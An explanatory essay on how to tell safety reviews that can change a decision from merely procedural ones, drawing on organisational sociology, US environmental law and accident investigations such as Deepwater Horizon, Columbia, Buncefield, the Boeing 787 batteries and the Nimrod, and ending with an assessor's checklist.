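# Telling Substantive Safety Reviews from Procedural Ones

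## What it means for a safety review to change an outcome

A safety review is any audit, evaluation, inspection or committee sign-off meant to inform a decision about whether something is safe enough to go ahead. Inspectors visit restaurant kitchens and nuclear plants, hospital committees go through proposed trials, and AI developers test new models before releasing them. Some of these reviews change what the organisation does, while others produce little more than a record that a review took place. The difference matters most to people who did not take part in the review. A hospital that buys a device, or a government that lets a developer release a model, usually sees only a certificate or a summary and has to judge what kind of review produced it.

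Suppose two manufacturers are about to launch an infusion pump, a machine that feeds a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate. A week before the launch, each convenes a five-person committee. Both committees read the test reports, ask questions for two hours, note a few minor defects, find no serious fault and sign. Their minutes are almost identical. Company A keeps its pumps in the warehouse until the committee has signed. If the committee had found that the pump could release a whole dose at once, the launch director would have sent it back to the designers. Company B shipped its pumps to hospitals two days before the meeting, and its director would have logged the same fault as something to fix in next year's model.

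Nobody could tell these reviews apart by reading their minutes, because they differ in what each director would have done if the committee had found a fault. Company A's engineers must also show the committee any failed test runs. If they had handed over only the successful ones, the committee would have signed off regardless of the pump's condition, and the director's willingness to stop the launch would have made no difference.

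A review is substantive when its findings depend on the real state of the system and the decision depends on those findings. A review is procedural when people carry it out and record it but at least one of these links is missing. A finding is a specific problem or conclusion that the reviewer reports. The decision owner is the person or body that can approve, delay, restrict or stop the thing under review. At both companies, this is the launch director.

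"Depends" has a counterfactual sense here. If the pump had been dangerous, the committee would probably have reported it; if the committee had reported it, the director would probably have acted. Both halves come in degrees, and a little arithmetic shows how they combine. Let *a* be the chance that the reviewers report a serious fault when there is one, and *b* the chance that they report one when there is none. Let *p* be the chance that the decision owner stops the launch after such a report, and *q* the chance that the owner stops it without one. A faulty system then has a chance *ap* + (1 − *a*)*q* of being stopped, and a sound system has a chance *bp* + (1 − *b*)*q*. Subtracting gives

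$$P(\text{stop} \mid \text{faulty}) - P(\text{stop} \mid \text{sound}) = (a - b)(p - q).$$

In an invented example, reviewers catch 80% of serious faults and raise a false alarm on 5% of sound systems. The owner stops half of the launches they flag and none of the others. Faulty launches then stop 40% of the time and sound ones 2.5% of the time, a gap of 37.5 percentage points. Perfect reviewers would raise the gap to 50 points. With the original reviewers, an owner who stopped every flagged launch would raise it to 75 points. If faulty and sound launches are equally likely to be stopped (*p* = *q*), the gap is zero however good the testing is, even if the owner cancels many launches for budget reasons.

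The formula assumes that the owner learns about the system only through the review. If an engineer mentions a fault to the owner outside the review, the review adds less. The formula also treats all serious faults alike, but a committee may be good at finding electrical faults and have nobody who can read the software. Its review would then be substantive for electrical hazards and procedural for software hazards.

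### When nothing changes, and when a great deal of work changes nothing

A review can be substantive even when it approves a sound system without changing anything. Company A's pump was released on schedule and as designed, but the committee would have decided differently if the pump had been worse. A long run of approvals therefore does not by itself show that a review is merely procedural. An occasional rejection does not show that a review works, either, because reviewers can reject a system for reasons unrelated to the hazard.

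In *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety*, the safety researchers Rae and Alexander (2017) use "probative blindness" for a safety activity that gives people confidence out of proportion to what it reveals about real problems. An activity counts as probatively blind, on their account, if it doesn't change what the organisation believes. Taken literally, this criterion would fault a careful test of a sound pump if its makers already believed it was sound. The criterion works better for the accidents they study, because in those cases there was a problem to find. Someone judging a review before anything has gone wrong needs to ask instead whether the review would have changed the organisation's beliefs if there had been a problem.

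A thorough review can still be procedural. The reviewers' skill, the number of tests and the length of the report affect how accurately the findings describe the system, but not whether the decision depends on those findings. A team of specialists can spend six months on a system and correctly describe its faults in a four-hundred-page report, but the review is procedural if the director who receives it has already signed the supply contract. A ten-minute check with a gauge may be substantive if the inspector has the authority to stop the production line.

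The report in the director's drawer did not affect the launch it was commissioned to inform. Engineers may still consult it for the next design, and a court may read it after an accident.

### The chain from a problem to an outcome

A safety review can fail at any of several steps between a fault in a system and a patient avoiding harm. A reviewer has to identify the fault and report it as a finding, the finding has to change what the decision owner believes, that belief has to change the decision, and the decision has to change what happens to the patient.

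Reviewers can miss a problem because they look in the wrong place, use tests too weak to expose it, or see only what the design team chose to show them. Rae and Alexander point out that regulators typically assume an activity that demonstrates safety would also have revealed danger. That assumption needs its own evidence, because a test that a dangerous pump would also pass gives no reason to think a pump is safe.

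Belief is the step people most often leave out. The reviewers may be alarmed while the person who can stop the launch is not. Rae and Alexander note that the beliefs that matter are often those of the people who interpret the results and decide on designs and operations, not those of the people who did the safety work. Important details can be lost before the results reach these decision-makers. For example, a committee may write that the risk is acceptable provided that the company resolves six open items, but an assistant shortens this for a slide and the director reads only that the risk is acceptable.

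People who believe a safety finding may still not act on it. A director may accept that the fault is real and launch anyway, because a competitor is ahead or because the penalty for delay is certain while an accident is only possible. Apollo Research tests advanced AI systems for dangerous capabilities and hidden aims. In *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023), it expects evaluations to reduce risk directly by identifying dangerous systems before anyone gives them the means to do damage. But it also says that auditors' recommendations need regulatory authority behind them to improve safety. Without that authority, the developer decides whether to act on a finding.

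A decision can also fail to change the outcome. The director may order a fix that does not work, or the company may restrict the pump to trained nurses and the hospitals may ignore the restriction. Organisations often record the finding as closed at this point, whether or not the problem is gone.

Reviews can also change an outcome without going through the chain. Engineers who know that a committee will examine their pump in March may look for faults in January and repair them. The committee then has no fault to report and approves the pump. This is the anticipatory effect, a change that people make before a review because they expect to be reviewed. Apollo Research hypothesises that an AI developer has more reason to be careful about what it trains and deploys if it expects an audit and expects to lose money or reputation by failing it. It also suggests that the mere existence of auditors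 may raise safety slightly. Apollo's business is auditing, so it has an interest in the claim, though the mechanism is plausible enough. Rae and Alexander describe a similar effect in engineering, where people who try to prove formally that a design meets its safety requirements can find ambiguous requirements and software bugs.

The anticipatory effect complicates the judgement in both directions. A valuable review can look ineffective because the makers have already fixed the problems and the reviewers find little. An empty review can prompt preparation for a while, because the engineers at company B may not know that the pumps ship regardless. Once they know, they lose most of their reason to prepare. People may also prepare for the review's questions and neglect the hazard, which can produce a tidy file in January without helping the patient. Apollo lists overfitting to audits, along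 with false confidence and "safety washing", among the ways auditing could go wrong. Measuring how much real repair the expectation of review produces requires a comparison with places that expected none.

### Where the idea comes from

Sociologists were writing about procedures that organisations keep up for show well before anyone applied the idea to safety reviews. Later work usually starts from Meyer and Rowan's *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). They asked why modern organisations have so many offices, policies and procedures when researchers kept finding that people largely ignored them in their daily work. They argued that these elements provide legitimacy, because laws, professions, funders and public opinion shape expectations of what a proper organisation has. Their examples include personnel departments, research units and safety programmes. Organisations that adopt such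 elements win support and are more likely to survive, whether or not the work improves.

The general rules an organisation adopts fit its particular work badly, and close inspection would mainly make the mismatch public. Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations therefore let their formal structure and their actual work drift apart, which is called decoupling. They leave the work to professionals, set vague goals, and avoid collecting figures on results ("Hospitals treat, not cure, patients"). They also keep inspection rare or ceremonial, because a real inspection might uncover problems and because it calls into question the assumption that everyone is competent and acting in good faith.

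The argument is especially relevant to safety because Meyer and Rowan expected ceremony to flourish where output is hard to appraise and organisations depend on others' confidence to survive. When output is easy to appraise, customers check it themselves and survival depends on efficiency. Safety is hard to appraise because an unsafe system can run for years without an accident, and during that time a bad review looks as good as a good one. Outsiders do not necessarily correct this. Meyer and Rowan argue that accrediting agencies, boards and government bodies often accept credentials at face value because doing so is more stable than relying on inspection.

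Meyer and Rowan's argument is theoretical, though. They illustrate their propositions and suggest studies that could test them, but they don't measure anything. Their paper therefore gives good reason to expect procedural reviews but doesn't show how common they are. They also don't treat ceremony as fraud. They think shared confidence could commit people to making things work informally, behind the official structure, and they leave open whether decoupled organisations do worse in the long run.

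Michael Power, a professor of accounting, had the same suspicion about auditing. In *The Audit Explosion* (1994) and *The Audit Society* (1997), he described how auditing in Britain had spread from company accounts into hospitals, universities and other public services, and argued that auditors increasingly checked an organisation's systems of control rather than the work itself. *Decoupling revisited* (Bromley, Hwang and Powell, 2012) quotes a passage in which Power gives as one sign of decoupling that an organisation sets up or enlarges units to manage the external auditors. This sign is only suggestive, because such a unit might shield the organisation from the auditors or might be the only office that gets their findings fixed.

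In Power's cases the audits do take place, so they don't fit the simple picture of a rule that exists only on paper. *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012) distinguished two kinds of decoupling. In policy–practice decoupling, an organisation adopts a rule but does not follow it. In means–ends decoupling, people follow the rule, but doing so does little for its purpose. Bromley and Powell argued that means–ends decoupling had become the more common and more important kind. Demands for accountability push organisations to do what their policies say, even when nobody knows whether the policies work. The consequences they describe are increasingly complicated internal structures, endless reform, and resources diverted from the organisation's main job.

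The pump-maker example shows why the distinction is useful. If a company's rules require a committee review and the members sign the form without meeting, that is policy–practice decoupling, and an auditor who asks for the minutes will find out. Company B's committee did meet, read the material and record its review. If the company's rules require no more than that, company B is fully compliant and will pass a compliance audit every year.

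There is some evidence that one label can cover very different practices. Bromley and colleagues interviewed the leaders of 200 randomly sampled nonprofit organisations around San Francisco about strategic planning, a business practice that funders often demand. Of the 200, 93 had a plan or were writing their first. What the leaders called a plan varied remarkably, and so did how they used it. Some had become fervent planners, while others never managed to put the document into practice. A funder who knew only that an organisation had a plan would therefore have learned very little about what the plan was or whether it was used. The study covered strategic plans rather than safety reviews, most of the organisations were small, and the leaders were describing their own conduct.

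Haack and Schoeneborn (2014), in *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory?*, object to calling both gaps "decoupling". They argue that decoupling in Meyer and Rowan's sense concerns how outsiders grant or withdraw legitimacy, whereas a means that fails to achieve its end is a technical matter of effectiveness and design. They also hold that the two ideas rest on incompatible theories, because a sociologist who takes goals to be socially constructed and always shifting has no fixed end for a means to be decoupled from. This theoretical objection matters little here, since keeping dangerous pumps from reaching patients is about as stable as goals get. Their practical point still applies, because exposure and enforcement may fix a committee that never meets but will not help company B, which needs to move its review to a different point in the schedule.

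The same commentary gives a reason not to dismiss a procedural review too early. Haack and Schoeneborn cite research on firms that had adopted social and environmental policies largely for show. These firms made public promises, found that critics could hold them to those promises, and gradually changed what they did. A procedural safety review might become substantive in the same way. However, that research concerns corporate responsibility policies, and it does not show whether a launch committee without power tends to gain it over time.

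Studies of how governments use research add the question of whether the evidence came before the decision. Weiss (1979), in *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, set out seven senses in which policy makers use research. The National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) gives a shorter, often-cited version. Use is instrumental when officials apply research directly to a decision, conceptual when research influences how they think about a problem, and tactical when they turn to research for strategic or symbolic reasons, such as justifying a position they already hold or defending inaction by pointing to a study under way.

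Instrumental use is the chain described above. Tactical use reverses it. The director decides to launch and then commissions a review to support the launch. The findings may be accurate, but a reader who sees only the final file, where the review is placed before the approval, may assume the review also came before the decision. A company can also announce a review to quiet its critics while it keeps selling the product, in which case the review serves its purpose before it produces any findings.

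Conceptual use is harder to classify. A committee's report may not affect the current launch but may change how the director thinks about alarms, so that the next pump is better. By the definition, the review was procedural with respect to the launch, because that decision did not depend on the findings. It may have been substantive with respect to a later decision that nobody had in mind when they commissioned it. It therefore makes sense to name the decision before asking whether the review could affect it. Someone who says a review "informed our thinking" may be right, but they are making a claim about some other decision and should be able to name it.

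### Two other meanings of the words

Accountants and American lawyers use "substantive" and "procedural" in senses of their own, and readers who move between these fields can easily go wrong.

In financial auditing, a "substantive procedure" is a direct test of the figures in the accounts, such as writing to a customer to confirm a debt or counting the stock in a warehouse. Auditors contrast this with a test of controls, in which they check whether the company's own safeguards against error worked properly. The accounting term describes only how an auditor reaches a finding. An auditor could check every debt by letter, discover that a large one does not exist, and sign the accounts anyway. That audit would be procedural in the sense defined above, even though it consisted entirely of substantive procedures.

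In American environmental law, the contrast concerns what a statute requires an agency to do. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to prepare an environmental impact statement before certain major decisions. The U.S. Supreme Court case *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989) arose from a developer's plan for a downhill ski resort in a national forest, which needed a Forest Service permit. According to LexPlug's summary of the case, the Court held that an agency must discuss how it might reduce the environmental damage, but that NEPA does not require it to adopt a complete plan for doing so before it approves the project.

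The Court returned to the point on 29 May 2025 in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, which it decided 8–0. Justice Brett Kavanaugh's opinion, quoted in E&E News' *Supreme Court sets tighter limits on NEPA reviews*, describes the Act as "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock", whose goal is to inform the agency's decision. The law firm Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision* adds that a court that sends a deficient analysis back to the agency does not always have to suspend the approval in the meantime.

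Both rulings concern what a judge can enforce, and leave open how an official uses a statement. If a forest supervisor reads that a resort would drive out the deer and refuses the permit for that reason, the review was substantive, even though the law calls the duty procedural. Another supervisor may promise the developer the permit and then commission an equally careful statement, and a court that looked only at the statement could find nothing wrong with it.

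## How safety reviews failed before engineering accidents

The final file of a safety review usually doesn't show how the reviewers worked. Accident investigators can find out because they take the equipment apart, recover the raw test results and question the people who signed the review. Their reports therefore contain unusually detailed accounts of reviews that approved dangerous systems.

Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2024), in *How audits fail according to accident investigations*, examined 44 major accident reports to find out what investigators mean when they criticise an audit. They looked for counterfactual statements, which describe what investigators thought could have happened but did not. A typical one is in *Buncefield* (2011), the COMAH Competent Authority's report on the 2005 explosion at an English oil depot. The Authority, made up of the two British regulators that oversee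 sites with major accident hazards, wrote that a closer look at actual practices would have shown that they differed from the safety manual.

That sentence assumes a job for auditors, which is to compare the manual with the work, and it identifies a way in which these auditors fell short. From statements of this kind Hutchinson and colleagues built up an ideal of what an audit should do and nine ways of failing to do it, which they sorted into four groups:

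- Audits did not give people an accurate understanding of a threat, because they misjudged how much it mattered.
- Audits did not lead to timely action, because they dealt inadequately with known problems that were getting worse.
- Audits did not help people manage problems effectively, and left confusion about what the audit was for and what it covered.
- Audits did not concentrate attention on the threats. Auditors neglected the critical hazards, looked at paperwork instead of operations, or missed a threat while praising the site's performance.

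The paper calls that last failure, praise combined with a missed threat, "failing silently". It can do more harm than having no audit, because a favourable audit gives managers a reason to drop worries they might otherwise have kept.

### Blind reviews and other kinds of failure

Investigators blame reviews for quite different faults, which need different remedies. Rae and Alexander's concept of probative blindness, the unearned confidence that a safety activity can give, is partly an attempt to separate these faults. Their definition has three elements: people carried out a specific safety activity at a particular time, somebody intended or believed it to provide new information about safety, and the organisation's belief about safety stayed the same afterwards.

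Under the first element, blindness describes a particular use of a technique, not the technique itself. Fault tree analysis, in which engineers work backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it, may reveal a great deal to one team and nothing to another. An assessor therefore can't clear a review just because it used a respected method. The second element excludes activities such as safety posters, which nobody expects to reveal anything. The third concerns what the decision makers believe, not what the engineers who did the work believe.

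Rae and Alexander studied four accidents. For each accident, they listed every safety activity in the investigation documents and compared it with five descriptions. One describes probative blindness, and each of the others differs from it on exactly one point.

| Description | Carried out? | Meant to inform? | Belief unchanged? | Linked to the accident? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity not performed | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
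| Not intended to be probative | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Neither blind nor safe | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Irrelevant | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Probative blindness | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

"Neither blind nor safe" describes a review that made people more aware of the danger without producing an effective response. Better tests would not have helped, because the decision makers already knew about the danger but lacked the ability or the will to act. A blind review needs better tests or a clearer account of the results.

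In practice, it is hard to tell whether people ignored a danger they recognized or failed to recognize it. Gyenes's paper on process safety auditing describes an accident before which managers received findings about the problems and took no follow-up action. They may have believed the findings and ignored them, or never believed them. Before another accident in the paper, internal and external audits both missed the flaws, which looks like a failure to recognize the danger.

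Rae and Alexander settle such cases by assuming that people acted reasonably given what they believed, then inferring those beliefs from what people did. They admit that actions alone can't distinguish a reasonable person with a false belief from a negligent person with a true one. Because of their assumption, they will tend to classify doubtful cases as blindness. They say that some language in the official report on the space shuttle Columbia supports "neither blind nor safe", which would mean that NASA knowingly accepted a risk, but they found no direct evidence for that reading and classed the shuttle reviews as blind.

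### Tests that could not have shown the fault

In January 2013, the lithium-ion batteries of two Boeing 787 airliners failed within nine days of each other, one on a parked aircraft at Boston's airport and the other in flight. In both, a short circuit in one cell led to overheating that spread to the cells beside it. According to Rae and Alexander, these batteries had passed several layers of review.

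The manufacturer, GS Yuasa, inspected every battery it made, partly with CT scans, to catch stray debris and wrinkles in the cell windings. It rejected fewer than 1% of them. After the accidents, investigators from the US National Transportation Safety Board found that the scanners' resolution settings were too coarse to show either kind of defect, so a battery with a wrinkle would have produced the same inspection record as one without. When the investigators took apart batteries that had been in service, they found many defects.

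In November 2006, GS Yuasa drove a steel nail through a cell to see what a short circuit would do. It concluded from one documented test that the failure would not spread to other cells or cause a fire. The company had not run the test at the battery's maximum operating temperature, had used a development unit instead of the final design, and had not fully reproduced how the battery sits in the aircraft. It had some reason for confidence, since it had more than 14,000 lithium cells of similar design in service and none had overheated in this way.

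Thales, which designed the subsystem around the batteries, used GS Yuasa's figures in its risk analysis. Boeing reviewed and used that analysis, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, reviewed Boeing's. The safety assessment estimated that a cell would vent with smoke less than once in ten billion flight hours. The fleet had two such events in its first 52,000 hours. If the estimate had been right, the chance of even one event in that time would have been less than about one in 190,000.

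Four organisations had formally reviewed the battery, but each treated the previous reviewer's conclusion as evidence, so the reviews did not amount to four independent opinions. Rae and Alexander describe them as an inverted pyramid standing on a few inadequate tests. None of the reviewers uncovered the faulty assumption that a failure would stay inside one cell. Extra layers of review add little when they all depend on the same measurement.

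A long safety review can also miss a critical hazard. The drilling rig Deepwater Horizon had a blowout preventer, a device that should cut through the drill pipe and seal the well in an emergency. The quantitative risk assessment for its control system alone was 472 pages long. In the 2010 disaster, the device failed because the pipe had buckled and was hard to cut, a possibility the assessment did not cover.

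At Buncefield the auditors missed the fault because they did not check whether anybody followed the procedures. On the night of 10 December 2005, a tank at the depot was filling with petrol when its gauge stuck. A separate high-level switch should then have shut the pipeline, but it was not working. More than 250,000 litres escaped, and the vapour exploded early the next morning, injuring over 40 people.

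The switch had a test lever, which a padlock was supposed to hold in the working position. The COMAH Competent Authority found that the maintenance contractor's staff did not fit the padlock, apparently because they thought it was an anti-tamper device. After the periodic tests, they left the lever either in the position that disabled the switch or free to fall into it, so the tank could be unprotected even though the alarm had worked during the test.

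The depot also had written systems for dealing with this sort of problem. Its legally required safety report called for a formal review whenever the operator replaced critical equipment, but nobody considered one when the switch was replaced in 2004. The report described the list of safety-critical parts as the product of a risk assessment, but the list was compiled without any real rationale. A contractor had written the report, and the operating company's board never scrutinised it. The COMAH Competent Authority concluded that auditors had concentrated on whether systems were in place and had not checked how good they were or, "most importantly", whether staff used them and whether they were effective.

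After the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery the same year, an independent panel reviewed BP's American refineries and reached a similar finding. Allford, in *The process safety audit*, quotes the panel as saying that the audits had mainly verified legal compliance and the presence of the required management systems. In Allford's summary, operators tend to check that their practice matches what they say they do, not what they should do. At Buncefield, the auditors had not checked even that. This was a plain case of policy–practice decoupling, which an auditor could have found by spending a shift in the control room with a copy of the manual.

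### Bad results explained away

Sometimes a test shows a fault, and the people running it decide that the test must be wrong. On 20 April 2010, the crew of Deepwater Horizon had to confirm that the cement at the bottom of an exploratory well in the Gulf of Mexico was holding back the oil and gas. They used a negative pressure test, in which the crew lowers the pressure in the drill pipe to zero. If the cement is sound, the pressure stays at zero and nothing flows; a rise in pressure means that something is leaking in.

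According to Rae and Alexander, the pressure rose during each of the crew's first three attempts at the test, and on the first they could not bring it all the way down beforehand. The crew then proposed that a "bladder effect" was raising the reading, with fluid in the surrounding pipe squeezing the drill pipe. They ran a further test on the kill line, a smaller pipe into the same well. That test was valid only if the kill line and the drill pipe were at the same pressure, but the drill pipe stayed at high pressure throughout while the kill line stayed low. The crew accepted this as a pass. The well blew out that day, and 11 people died.

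Rae and Alexander use "double dipping" to mean repeating an unfavourable test until it gives a good result. They found this in the laboratory testing of the cement. Three tests showed that the mixture was unstable, and people blamed the test conditions. A fourth test finished only after the cement was in the well. Two related practices are changing the analysis until it gives an acceptable answer and changing the standard after seeing the result.

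Tests can go wrong, so a retest is often the right response. An assessor needs to know whether the team had evidence of a faulty test besides the unwelcome result, and whether it had written down in advance what would count as a failure. The Deepwater Horizon crew had no independent evidence for the bladder effect, according to Rae and Alexander, and the final test did not pass on a strict reading of its criteria.

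NASA's engineers had more time to get used to their bad results. The space shuttle's designers had required that no debris come off the external fuel tank. Debris came off on the first flight, and on several later ones a large piece of insulating foam called the left bipod ramp broke away. After one piece struck the heat shield, NASA resolved the matter at the review before the next flight by discussing the repair, without mentioning future risk. After another loss of foam caused the largest area of tile damage so far, NASA closed the hazard report as an "accepted risk". Rae and Alexander note that this "report" appears to have been a single line in a hazard log.

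Shortly before Columbia's last flight, briefing slides for another mission described the tank as safe to fly, and an accompanying report gave a 99% probability that no foam would come off the tank's foam ramps. The calculation left out several known losses and averaged the left ramp with the right one. It also counted flights with no recorded loss as flights with no loss, although on many of them nobody had seen or recorded the state of the ramp. Investigators later estimated the chance of losing the left ramp at 10%.

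In January 2003, foam struck Columbia's wing during launch. Engineers estimated the damage with a program called Crater, which predicted a dangerous amount. They believed that Crater exaggerated, so they used their own judgement and concluded that the damage was acceptable. Nobody had validated the program for this kind of impact, and the engineer who ran it had used it only twice before, so a reassuring result would have been no more reliable than an alarming one. If the team would have accepted a reassuring result but discounted an alarming one, running Crater could only have increased their confidence.

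The managers applied a similar double standard. The accident board found that they required engineers to prove the strike had made the flight unsafe, rather than that it was still safe. Rae and Alexander link this to psychological research on motivated scepticism, the tendency to examine unwelcome information more critically than welcome information, though they say no one has tested it directly on safety results.

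### Warnings lost on the way to the decision

The engineers who assessed Columbia's wing before the shuttle broke up on re-entry on 1 February were not confident in their conclusion. They had asked for outside images of the damage, but nobody passed on the request. By the time their analysis reached the mission managers, most of the doubt had been lost, and the managers took it as confirmation of what they already thought. According to Rae and Alexander, the engineers' work was informative about what it covered but missed what mattered most.

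The risk assessment for Australia's home insulation programme left officials knowing less than before. In February 2009 the Australian government announced a subsidy for home insulation, which drew many inexperienced installers into the trade. At a consultation meeting that month, industry representatives warned officials about electrocution from foil insulation and told them about deaths in New Zealand. The officials did not ask for more information. Over the next two months they and their consultants held risk workshops, but the resulting risk register left out training, competence and workplace safety. Four people died on the programme between October 2009 and February 2010, two of them electrocuted while fixing foil with metal staples.

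Officials had told the minister about a "comprehensive risk assessment". At the later inquiry, the consultants said they had only run the process and the department had identified the risks, while the department's staff said they had hired the consultants as the experts. In the first phase, inspections covered fewer than 1% of installations and mostly consisted of checking paperwork for fraud.

The loss of a British military aircraft three years earlier shows what a reader could have found in the document itself. Haddon-Cave (2017) recounts in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230 caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Leaking fuel had ignited on an exposed hot pipe. Charles Haddon-Cave had led the official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), and directed much of his criticism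 at the aircraft's safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

The Nimrod safety case took nearly four years, from 2001 to 2005, and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage from the Haddon-Cave Review in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*. BAE Systems carried out the first two phases and a Ministry of Defence team the third, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. The Review's summary, which appears in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, states that BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". These figures overlap because some hazards carried both labels, including H73, the fire hazard at the hot pipe.

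Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems, at handover meetings in 2004, gave the ministry's team and QinetiQ the misleading impression that it had finished the task properly and that they could sign it off. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* summarises the findings, including that the ministry accepted the work with little review or challenge. Haddon-Cave judged that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft.

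Anyone could have noticed this problem by counting the unresolved hazards, even without understanding fuel systems. Open hazards are normal while work is going on, and an honest list of them is a good sign. They become a problem when a decision owner accepts the work as complete without resolving them. Marking a hazard "closed" doesn't show that it was adequately addressed either, as NASA's one-line acceptance of the foam risk illustrates.

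Rae and Alexander trace part of the Nimrod failure to the start of the safety case, quoting Haddon-Cave's finding that the people who produced it already believed the aircraft type was safe. They set out to document that belief, and the form of a safety case suited that aim. Haddon-Cave recommended calling such documents "risk cases". Rae and Alexander think that renaming a common practice would cause confusion, but they agree with him that it matters whether people are looking for problems or trying to show that there are none.

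### How far hindsight undermines this evidence

Researchers chose these reviews because accidents followed them, and the same faults may be just as common in organisations that never have an accident. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 out of 1,000 chemical plants will have a major accident, and that auditors at 9 of those 10 looked only at paperwork. If auditors at 891 of the other 990 plants did the same, a plant with paper-only audits has a 9 in 900 chance of an accident. That is 1%, the same as for plants in general. If auditors at only 99 of the other plants did so, the chance is 9 in 108, or about 8%. A researcher who reads only accident reports finds paper-only audits at 9 out of 10 plants in both cases, so reading more of these reports won't show whether plants with such audits are more likely to have an accident.

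Rae and Alexander concede most of this. They call their claims about causes "cautious hypotheses" and warn that the mechanisms they describe are visible only in hindsight, so their list is "not a spotter's guide". They also took the causal claims in official accident reports at face value. They write that researchers would have to test their conclusions by studying safety activities where no accident occurred and counting how often these lead to significant changes in design or operations.

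They also think that many and perhaps most organisations that work with safety-critical systems have the conditions behind blindness, such as strong prior confidence, a concern with compliance, and no time or money to fix what a review finds. They see this as a reason to be sceptical of safety activities in general. But if most organisations have these conditions and few have disasters, an assessor who finds the conditions learns very little about whether a disaster is coming.

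Some evidence comes from outside accident investigations. *Weighing the pig never made it heavier* (Blewett and O'Keeffe, 2011) examined workplace safety audits in South Australia and identified five kinds of failure: no participation by workers, paperwork produced for the audit's sake, pursuit of the audit score as a goal in itself, confusion over criteria, and auditors who lacked independence or skill. The paperwork and the confusion also appear in Hutchinson and colleagues' list. This overlap makes it less likely that accident investigators invented these faults and more likely that the faults are widespread, but it does not show whether they are more common before accidents. Hutchinson's *Audit masquerade*, which he discussed on the podcast *The Safety of Work*, studies what audits recommend by examining 327 corrective actions.

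Hindsight also affects how investigators describe a single case. Dekker (2002), later a co-author of the study of 44 reports, urged investigators to work out why people did what they did, instead of judging them for not doing what everyone now knows they should have done. The consultancy Adaptive Capacity Labs objects to all counterfactual reasoning, arguing that investigators who use it analyse an imaginary system and neglect why people's actions made sense in the real one. Hutchinson and colleagues partly avoid this objection by treating "could have" statements as evidence of what investigators expect from audits. But they then advise practitioners to evaluate their own audits against the resulting criteria, and investigators' expectations aren't evidence that an audit which meets them prevents accidents.

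Dekker's advice is also useful to an assessor. On the day of the blowout, people aboard Deepwater Horizon celebrated seven years without an injury that made anyone miss a day's work. The crew regarded the pressure test as routine and expected it to pass, so an innocent explanation for a strange reading must have seemed more likely than a failed well. Competent and well-meaning people can run a review that overlooks danger, and an assessor who looks only for carelessness will fail to recognize the problem.

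The objection weakens some signs more than others. It greatly weakens the case for tight deadlines, confident managers and a fondness for procedure, because that case depends on finding them before accidents, and they may be present everywhere. It does much less to weaken the evidence from the battery scans. A scanner that can't show a wrinkle provides no information about wrinkles at any factory, whether or not an aircraft later catches fire, and someone could have discovered this in 2006 by scanning a wrinkled cell. Likewise, a safety case that doesn't assess the main fire hazard gives no assurance about fire, even if the aircraft is retired without an accident.

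An assessor can establish signs of that second sort without knowing the outcome, but they show only that a review provides little information about a particular hazard, not that an accident will follow. Investigators know which hazard to look at because the accident has already happened. The 787 went through many inspections, and before January 2013 nothing singled out the battery scans as the ones to worry about. An assessor therefore has to start with the hazards that could do the most harm and ask about the tests relevant to them.

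### Signs to look for

- The reviewers can't say what result a dangerous system would have produced. GS Yuasa's scans would have looked the same with or without the defects.
- Several approvals lead back to one measurement. Thales, Boeing and the FAA all relied on GS Yuasa's battery tests.
- The team repeated or reinterpreted a failed test until it passed, with no independent evidence that the test was at fault. The Deepwater Horizon crew did this with the well pressure.
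- People cite earlier flights, or earlier approvals, as proof that a known defect is harmless. NASA did so with the foam, and counted missing records as good results.
- The engineers' own report is less certain than the summary that the decision owner read. Columbia's mission managers received the conclusion without most of the doubt.
- A hazard appears in early notes and is missing from the final register, with no explanation. In Australia this happened to the safety of the insulation installers.
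- The decision owner accepted the work as complete while serious hazards were still open or unclassified, as on the Nimrod.
- The auditors confirmed that a procedure existed and never watched anyone follow it. This was the regulators' main complaint about the audits at Buncefield.
- The report praises the site's general performance and has little to say about the hazard that could kill the most people. Hutchinson and colleagues found investigators describing this pattern in their 44 accident reports.

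## Checking whether the review could have changed the decision

An assessor can make a first check without understanding the technology. The plans, minutes, contracts and test records that most organisations keep are usually enough to work out whether the decision was still open when the review took place. The assessor needs to find five things in them.

- The decision. "Is the pump safe?" is only a question, whereas "ship the first 500 pumps on 3 March" is something a director can cancel.
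- The decision owner. If a committee "advises the leadership team", somebody on that team must have had the authority to delay, restrict or stop the launch, and the assessor needs a name or a post.
- The date on which the decision became hard to reverse. This often falls before the formal approval. For company B, which shipped its infusion pumps two days before its committee met, it was the day the pumps left the warehouse. For another company it might be the day it signed a supply contract with heavy penalties for delay.
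- A result that would have changed the decision. "Any single fault that releases more than an hour's dose at once" is clear enough to apply. "Serious concerns" is not, because people can argue afterwards about which concerns are serious.
- Evidence that the organisation fixed this result before the tests began.

The review also has to finish early enough for the owner to respond. A report that arrives the evening before a launch technically comes before the decision, but if a redesign takes three months and the hospitals have already scrapped their old pumps, the director may have no acceptable way to respond.

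Some answers may be missing for innocent reasons. A small company may never write down a stopping point that everyone there understands. The assessor can then ask the director to describe a result that would have stopped the launch. It is a bad sign if the director can't think of one that the tests could have produced. Even a good answer is weaker evidence than a written rule, since after a clean result the director can easily say that a bad one would have stopped the launch.

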